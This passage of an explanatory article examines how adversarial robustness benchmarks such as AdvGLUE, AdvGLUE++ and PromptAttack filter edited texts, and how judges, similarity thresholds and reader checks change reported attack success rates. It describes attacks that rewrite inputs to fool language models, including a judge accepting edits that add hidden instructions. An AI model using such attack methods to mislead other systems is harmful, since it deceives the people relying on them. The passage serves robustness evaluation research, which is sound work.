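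Klein then had two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read 100 of the Amazon edits that both judges had accepted. The two models agreed on 73% of the edits. Depending on the model, 12% to 22% of the edits that added or removed a negation were judged to have changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or to have broken the text. In one example, "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary", which is much weaker praise. Klein did not compare these two models with human readers, so their verdicts do not show which of the disputed edits were valid.

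Tran tested a judge, Llama-3.3-70B, with edits that it should reject. It labeled the meaning as unchanged for an average of 67% of edits intended to preserve it, but for only 15% of those that added hidden instructions or otherwise changed the content. Tran also measured edit distance to make sure the judge wasn't just approving texts that had hardly changed. But the test used only six input texts, and the judge accepted a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

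A judge's accuracy on ordinary text may not carry over to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful.

### When the judge and the victim make the same mistakes

Like the filter by Lei and colleagues, a language-model judge can make the same mistakes as the victim model and reject the valid edits that reveal them. Suppose an attack finds valid edits that fool the victim on 180 of 900 texts, for a true success rate of 20%. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of these edits, 162 remain and the measured success rate is 18%. If it makes the victim's mistake on 60% of them and rejects those, 72 remain and the measured rate is 8%, which makes the victim look much more robust than it is.

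In the extreme case, the same model is both victim and judge. Every successful attack changes the victim's label, so if the model answers consistently, it will reject every successful edit as invalid. The LBA study avoids this by using GPT-4o to judge edits that fooled BERT. But in another of the study's experiments, attacks on a version of GPT-4o using short film reviews succeeded 71.7% of the time. When GPT-4o gives an edited review a new label, the edit may have changed the sentiment, or GPT-4o may have made a mistake. The volunteers' similar results suggest that mistakes by GPT-4o were not the main cause of the new labels.

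Sultana and colleagues used the same model as attacker, victim and judge in their main experiments. The judge compares meanings instead of assigning labels, so it can accept an edit that fools the victim. But because the same model wrote the edit, it may also miss changes in meaning that it introduced. They also tested attacks on Llama-3-70B, with GPT-4o as both attacker and judge.

A judge from another company reduces the risk of shared mistakes but does not eliminate it. Builders can estimate the remaining risk by having people read a random sample of the edits that the judge rejected, especially those that fooled the victim. They can also repeat the analysis with different judges, as Klein did with edits accepted by each judge alone, by either and by both. The methods under test ranked similarly each time, but on the restaurant reviews the size of the measured effects depended on the filter.

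## How robustness benchmarks combine and report the filters

Benchmark builders usually apply several filters in a row, each only to the edits that passed the earlier ones. If a benchmark's builders report only that "10% of the edits survived", the other 90% can include both edits that readers judged invalid and edits that failed some unrelated requirement. Wang and colleagues report how many edits each step removed for AdvGLUE, the adversarial version of the GLUE tasks, so these two groups can be separated.

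### How AdvGLUE selects its items

AdvGLUE covers five tasks: sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), inference (MNLI), two-label inference on a smaller dataset (RTE), and judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Wang and colleagues left out GLUE's grammaticality task because it had no well-defined automatic attacks.

They ran five word-level attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, and three attacks that rewrite whole sentences. The victim models were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A successful edit had to pass four steps:

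1. An edit that fooled one of the three models must also fool the other two.
2. A word-level edit may change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, there is no fixed minimum similarity. The builders rank the edits by BERTScore and keep those with the highest scores.
3. Five crowdworkers label the edited text, and at least four must agree.
4. The label they agree on must be the original one.

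The crowdworkers first had to label at least 17 of 20 unedited practice items correctly. The table gives averages over the eight attacks. Kappa measures how much the readers agreed beyond chance.

| Task | Attack success before filtering | After all four steps | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.48% | 6.47% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| MNLI | 65.51% | 3.77% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| RTE | 71.39% | 6.85% | 0.38 | 0.66 |
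| QNLI | 64.25% | 3.87% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| QQP | 42.28% | 1.99% | 0.30 | 0.51 |

These averages weight every attack equally, although success rates vary widely. On SST-2, success before filtering ranged from 97.69% for T3, which rewrites sentences with a neural network, to 0.57% for AdvFever, which applies fixed templates. SST-2 has 872 development sentences, so AdvFever's result represents about five successful edits per victim model. The filters removed 60% of these, which lowers the paper's average filter rate for SST-2 to 85.8%. Calculating the filter rate from the two success rates in the table instead gives 1 − 6.47 / 63.48, or 89.8%.

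Part of the rise in kappa is automatic, because step 3 keeps only items on which at least four of five readers agree. When exactly four agree, 6 of the 10 pairs of readers match, so observed agreement after step 3 can't be below 60%. With two equally common labels, that guarantees a kappa of at least (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. A kappa of 0.52 corresponds to an observed agreement of 76%, so the readers were unanimous on about 40% of the remaining SST-2 items and had one dissenter on the rest.

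The paper's "human accuracy" has a similar minimum. Wang and colleagues compare one randomly chosen reader's answer with the majority label and report 87% on SST-2, but the four-of-five rule already ensures a score of about 80%. Readers who took no part in the selection would give a fairer figure.

### Were 90% of the edits invalid?

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the edits either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The breakdown in the appendix does not support this. The table shows what happened to every 100 successful word-level edits, averaged over the five attacks. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of edits that readers rejected, out of those they were shown.

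| Task | Did not transfer | Changed over 15% of words | Readers disagreed | Readers chose another label | Kept | Rejected by readers, of those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 68% |

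Readers saw about 22 of every 100 successful SST-2 edits and rejected 12. Most of the others were dropped because they did not fool all three models, which does not make them invalid. For example, a good synonym that fools only BERT still reveals a real error by BERT. The invalid share on SST-2 could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 90%.

The readers' rejection rates of 53% to 71% are a better guide, but they don't apply directly to the unread edits. Requiring transfer favours invalid edits, because an edit that changes the correct label should change the output of every good model. Suppose 30 of 100 successful edits are invalid. If 80% of the invalid edits transfer but only 20% of the valid ones do, 24 invalid and 14 valid edits remain. The invalid share rises from 30% to 63% before any reader sees a text. The 15% limit may have the opposite effect, because it removes heavy edits, which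 are often worse.

Workers also disagree about unedited texts. In a separate test, qualified workers correctly labeled 89.2% of unedited SST-2 items and 80.4% of unedited MNLI items. If five such workers made independent errors, about 9% of unedited SST-2 items and a quarter of unedited MNLI items would fail the four-of-five rule. A benchmark builder can measure the rejection rate for unedited items by mixing them into the workers' batches, then subtract it from the rate for edited items.

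The overall filter rate also hides large differences between attacks. On SST-2, it is nearly the same for TextBugger (90.0%) and TextFooler (90.6%), but readers rejected only 22% of the TextBugger edits they saw, compared with 63% of TextFooler's. TextBugger lost more of its edits to the 15% limit than any other word-level attack on this task. Its edits are mostly misspellings that readers can decode, so the limit probably discarded many valid ones.

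### What an AdvGLUE score measures

Wang and colleagues exempted human-written AdvGLUE items and distractions, such as added web links, from these steps because they considered them valid by definition or because people had already checked them. They make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, or 35%. Some, such as the human-written inference items, are not edits of GLUE texts.

The items that passed keep their labels, but some of the edits change the meaning. One accepted edit changes "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which strangers have "influenced your life the most", yet the edited question is still officially labeled a duplicate of one about who has had the greatest influence.

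A model's error rate on AdvGLUE is also not an attack success rate, because the test set consists largely of edits chosen for having fooled BERT and RoBERTa models. A large BERT model scored 93.2% on the ordinary SST-2 items and 33.0% on AdvGLUE's, but this does not mean that attacks succeed on two-thirds of all reviews. On average, an attack produced an edit that passed every step for only 6.47% of the sentences a victim model had labeled correctly.

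Selecting items for transfer makes them useful for testing other models. ELECTRA, which was not a victim model, fell from an average of 93.2 on GLUE to 41.7 on AdvGLUE, a lower score than RoBERTa's. But items that transfer to other models of that period may not stay hard for later ones.

### AdvGLUE++ and the effect of a word limit

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by a team that included several of AdvGLUE's creators, introduced a second dataset, AdvGLUE++. The attacks were again word- and character-level, but they targeted three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024) say in *An LLM Can Fool Itself* that the edits were added to the dataset without filtering.

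Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE++ with and without AdvGLUE's 15% limit on changed words. With the limit, the average attack success rate fell from 39.23% to 6.64%. On RTE it fell from 51.78% to 4.17%, so more than nine-tenths of the successful attacks on that task had changed over 15% of the words.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on heavy edits. The removed edits were not necessarily all invalid, since no reader judged them for this comparison and the limit also removes harmless misspellings. Xu and colleagues show several AdvGLUE++ items with BERTScores below 0.85 whose meaning has clearly changed, and they consider unfiltered success rates meaningless.

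Evaluators still use the unfiltered data. QCRI, a research institute in Qatar, runs a testing platform called aiXamine that scores models on the complete AdvGLUE++ set for RTE. The score is the share of items on which the model predicts the original label. If an edit removed the evidence for an entailment, a model that correctly answers "not entailment" is marked wrong. Items that the model would have got wrong without the edit also lower the score.

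### Reverting rejected edits to the original

Xu and colleagues also created an attack of their own, PromptAttack, which asks the victim model to rewrite a text so that the meaning stays the same but the model's label changes. There are nine instructions, from adding typos to paraphrasing the sentence. A filter then decides which text to use for scoring. For an original x and an edit x̃, it works like this:

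$$g(x, \tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} \tilde{x} & \text{if } h_{\text{word}}(x, \tilde{x}) \leq \tau_1 \text{ and } h_{\text{BERT}}(x, \tilde{x}) \geq \tau_2 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here, h_word is the word modification rate and h_BERT is the BERTScore F1. The limit τ₁ on the word modification rate is 15% for character-level and word-level edits. Sentence-level edits have no such limit, so only the BERTScore threshold τ₂ restricts them.

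If an edit fails the filter, the original text takes its place. The victim model answered the original correctly, so the item counts as a failed attack. The alternative is to leave rejected items out of the calculation, which can give a very different result. Suppose a model answers 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack edits all of them and changes 400 of the answers. The filter rejects 500 edits, including 300 of the successful ones:

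| Treatment of rejected edits | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Revert to the original | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Leave out | 100 / 500 | 20% |

The first filtered figure is the share of all attacks in which an acceptable edit fooled the model, while the second is the share of acceptable edits that fooled it. Researchers have to specify which figure they are reporting, and readers can convert one into the other using the share of edits that passed the filters.

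With the revert rule, any filter lowers the success rate, even one that removes edits at random. Keeping a random 17% of the AdvGLUE++ edits would also cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 39% to about 6.6%. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether a filter removes invalid edits rather than valid ones.

The rule also depends on the model giving the same answer each time it receives the same text. If the benchmark replaces a rejected edit with the original text and queries the model again, a different answer can count as a successful attack, even though the model never saw the edit. Reusing the model's first answer to the original text avoids this.

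### Using the average score as a minimum

For each task, Xu and colleagues set τ₂ to the average BERTScore of AdvGLUE's items. The thresholds range from 0.924 for QQP to 0.938 for RTE, with 0.933 for SST-2. They computed BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, and their formula does not include baseline rescaling. Rescaling with a baseline of about 0.83 would change these thresholds to roughly 0.55 to 0.63.

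An average is an odd choice for a minimum score because many of the averaged items score below it. If five accepted items score 0.89, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.965, their average is 0.933, and a filter with that threshold would reject two of them. If AdvGLUE's scores are spread fairly evenly around their average, the threshold taken from that average would reject about half of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues did not apply the threshold to AdvGLUE because they considered its items already filtered.

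The rule is particularly strict for new paraphrases, which have to match AdvGLUE's average BERTScore. That average includes misspellings and single-word replacements, which tend to score high because they leave most of the text unchanged. AdvGLUE's sentence-level edits also had to rank high on BERTScore to be included, which raises the average further.

The threshold can also be too loose to catch edits that reverse the meaning. In the earlier example, a 12-token text with one antonym swapped in had a BERTScore of 0.956, well above all six thresholds. The average score of accepted edits doesn't show how the rejected ones scored. If the edits that AdvGLUE's readers rejected also averaged 0.93, the threshold would not separate the two groups. Benchmark builders who have both groups can compare their scores directly. If they have only the accepted edits, a low percentile is a more sensible minimum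 than the average, since a threshold at the 5th percentile would keep 95% of them.

When Xu and colleagues added the filter, PromptAttack's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell much less than AdvGLUE++'s. For the PromptAttack version with five example edits in the prompt, the rate fell from 59.15% to 48.34%. The smaller drop is weak evidence that PromptAttack's edits are better, because the attack optimises the measure that the filter uses. It tries all nine instructions and, among the edits that fool the model, picks the one with the highest BERTScore. The word limit that removed most of the successful AdvGLUE++ edits also doesn't apply to PromptAttack's sentence-level edits.

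The sentence-level edits matter most for SST-2, where adding the example edits to the prompt raised the success rate of paraphrases from 10.4% to 39.2% and that of changes in sentence structure from 17.6% to 48.9%. On MNLI, neither changed by more than about two points. One possible reason is that the prompt calls for a sentence with the same meaning that "should be classified as positive", and the easiest way to get a positive label is to write a positive sentence, even if that reverses the meaning. BERTScore often misses such reversals, so readers would have to check for them.

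Xu and colleagues released the edits that this version made against GPT-3.5 as a dataset called AdvGLUE-GPT. They rely on the filter to guarantee that the dataset's items keep their meaning. Anyone using the dataset should first have people label a sample, starting with the sentiment items.

### Does a smiley keep the sentiment?

In the best-known PromptAttack example, the original review says the film's "only excitement" comes when the credits start and the audience can go home. The attack adds ":)" after the last word, and GPT-3.5 changes its label from negative to positive.

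This edit is probably valid. The reviewer still says the best part of the film was leaving, and the smiley reads as sarcasm or relief. Most readers would still call the review negative, so GPT-3.5 made a genuine error.

The instruction behind the edit is to add up to two "extraneous characters", but a smiley is not extraneous in a sentiment task. If a review said only "Well, that was two hours", adding ":)" could turn a complaint into mild approval, and ":(" could do the reverse. In a longer review, either edit would be small enough to pass most similarity filters. A sentiment benchmark should therefore treat emoticons like opinion words and have human readers check these edits. The same characters would rarely matter in a task such as QNLI.

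This kind of edit also accounts for few of PromptAttack's successes. Adding characters to the end fooled GPT-3.5 on only 3.9% of SST-2 items, or 5.5% when the prompt included examples.

### Filters in newer benchmarks

Many benchmarks for recent language models edit the instruction instead of the test item. *PromptRobust* (2023), first published as PromptBench, attacks prompts such as a request to classify a review. The correct answer depends on the review, so editing the instruction doesn't change it as long as a reader can still tell what the task is. Five volunteers compared 100 edited prompts with the originals and found at least 85% of them acceptable.

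That check only estimates validity, because unacceptable prompts outside the sample stay in the benchmark. If the 85% applies to the whole sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 77% and 91%.

Some benchmarks rely on the attack, or on an instruction to a language model, to preserve the meaning. In *SciTrust 2.0*, Herron, Yin and Wang (2025) tested language models on science questions. For multiple-choice questions, they used TextAttack to run three attacks against Llama2-7B: TextFooler, TextBugger and one that appends distracting statements. They then gave the edited questions to seven other models. For open-ended questions, they asked GPT-4o to make the edits. In one prompt, they told it to duplicate characters in 20% of the words, delete a "non-critical" character in 15% and swap neighbouring characters in 10%, while keeping the text readable.

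Herron and colleagues describe no validity check on the results of either method. The lack of a check is a particular risk with TextFooler, because a near-synonym of a technical term can have a different technical meaning. Replacing "speed" with "acceleration" in a physics question, for example, changes the answer. TextFooler generally caused the largest drops in accuracy, but without a check it is unclear how much of the drop comes from questions that the edits made invalid. The study uses BERTScore to compare the models' answers with reference answers, not to filter the edits.

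Another kind of filter keeps only the edits that lower a model's accuracy the most. *CREME* (2025), which presents a method for making code-writing models more robust, starts from 164 Python problems with reworded or misspelled descriptions. It keeps a prompt only if the edit lowers the model's accuracy by at least 0.3, to exclude random variation.

Like the transfer requirement, this favours invalid edits. If an edit changes "largest" to "smallest" in a problem description, a good model will write a different program and fail the original tests. The drop in accuracy will be large, so the prompt will stay in the benchmark. A method that improves the score on these prompts may be teaching the model to ignore their meaning. Checking validity before measuring the drop would avoid the problem.

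Brittlebench (2026) prevents one common kind of damage before any filtering by keeping its typo generator from changing equations. The language-model check described earlier found damage in only about 0.2% of the questions. Romanou and colleagues also had three experts label 35 items per benchmark for each of the four riskiest edit types.

Readers can use this figure to check whether invalid items could explain the results. If 0.2% of the edited questions are damaged, and each turns a correct answer into a wrong one, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. The most harmful word-level edit lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Invalid items can therefore account for only a small part of these drops, unless the judge missed most of the damaged questions.

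Romanou and colleagues also report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between the embeddings of original and edited questions, but they do not use it to decide which items to keep.

The perturber catalogue gives a validity rate for each family of edits instead of a single threshold. Its language-model judge rated all the formatting, punctuation-style and padding edits as preserving meaning, but only 74% of the word-level ones. A benchmark builder can use these rates to decide which edits need checking. Tran chose edit distance as a second measure because embedding cosine correlates with the judge's verdicts (rank correlation 0.57) and so adds less independent information. However, edit distance shows only that the text has changed, so it can't reveal an error by the judge.

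### What to report

A change in average accuracy can hide most of an edit's effect. In a preview of a larger study, Tran replaced words in science questions with words people often confuse with them. About 50 of each model's answers changed, but average accuracy hardly moved for any model because the edits corrected roughly as many answers as they broke. An attack success rate counts only the broken answers, so a report should give both that rate and the change in average accuracy.

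For the filters, five entries are enough to show how much of a result depends on them. The first row of this table is an invented example, and the others use published figures:

| Benchmark and victim | Raw success | Filtered success | Threshold | Scoring model | Confirmed by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sentiment benchmark | 60.0% | 24.0% | BERTScore F1 ≥ 0.98, not rescaled | RoBERTa-large, layer 17, no idf | 81 of 100 sampled edits |
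| AdvGLUE, SST-2, average of three victims | 63.5% | 6.5% | 15% of words, or highest BERTScores | – | All curated edits; 47% of the word-level edits read |
| AdvGLUE++, GPT-3.5 | 39.2% | 6.6% | 15% of words | None | – |
| PromptAttack with examples, GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 48.3% | BERTScore F1 ≥ 0.924 to 0.938; 15% of words for smaller edits | RoBERTa-large | – |

AdvGLUE's filtered figure also reflects the transfer requirement and the readers' decisions, so it is not comparable with the two below it.

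In the invented example, the victim model labels 900 reviews correctly. The attack changes 540 of those labels, and 216 of the successful edits pass the filter, which is 24.0% of the 900 reviews. Readers check a random sample of 100 of these 216 edits and find that 81% keep the correct label, so the confirmed success rate is 24.0% × 0.81, or 19.4%. Given the sample size, the rate could plausibly be from 17% to 21%.

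The filter also rejected 324 successful edits. If readers check 100 of those and find 45 valid, about 146 valid edits are missing from the filtered figure. Adding them to the 175 confirmed ones gives 321, so the attack found a valid edit for about 36% of the 900 reviews, nearly twice the confirmed rate.
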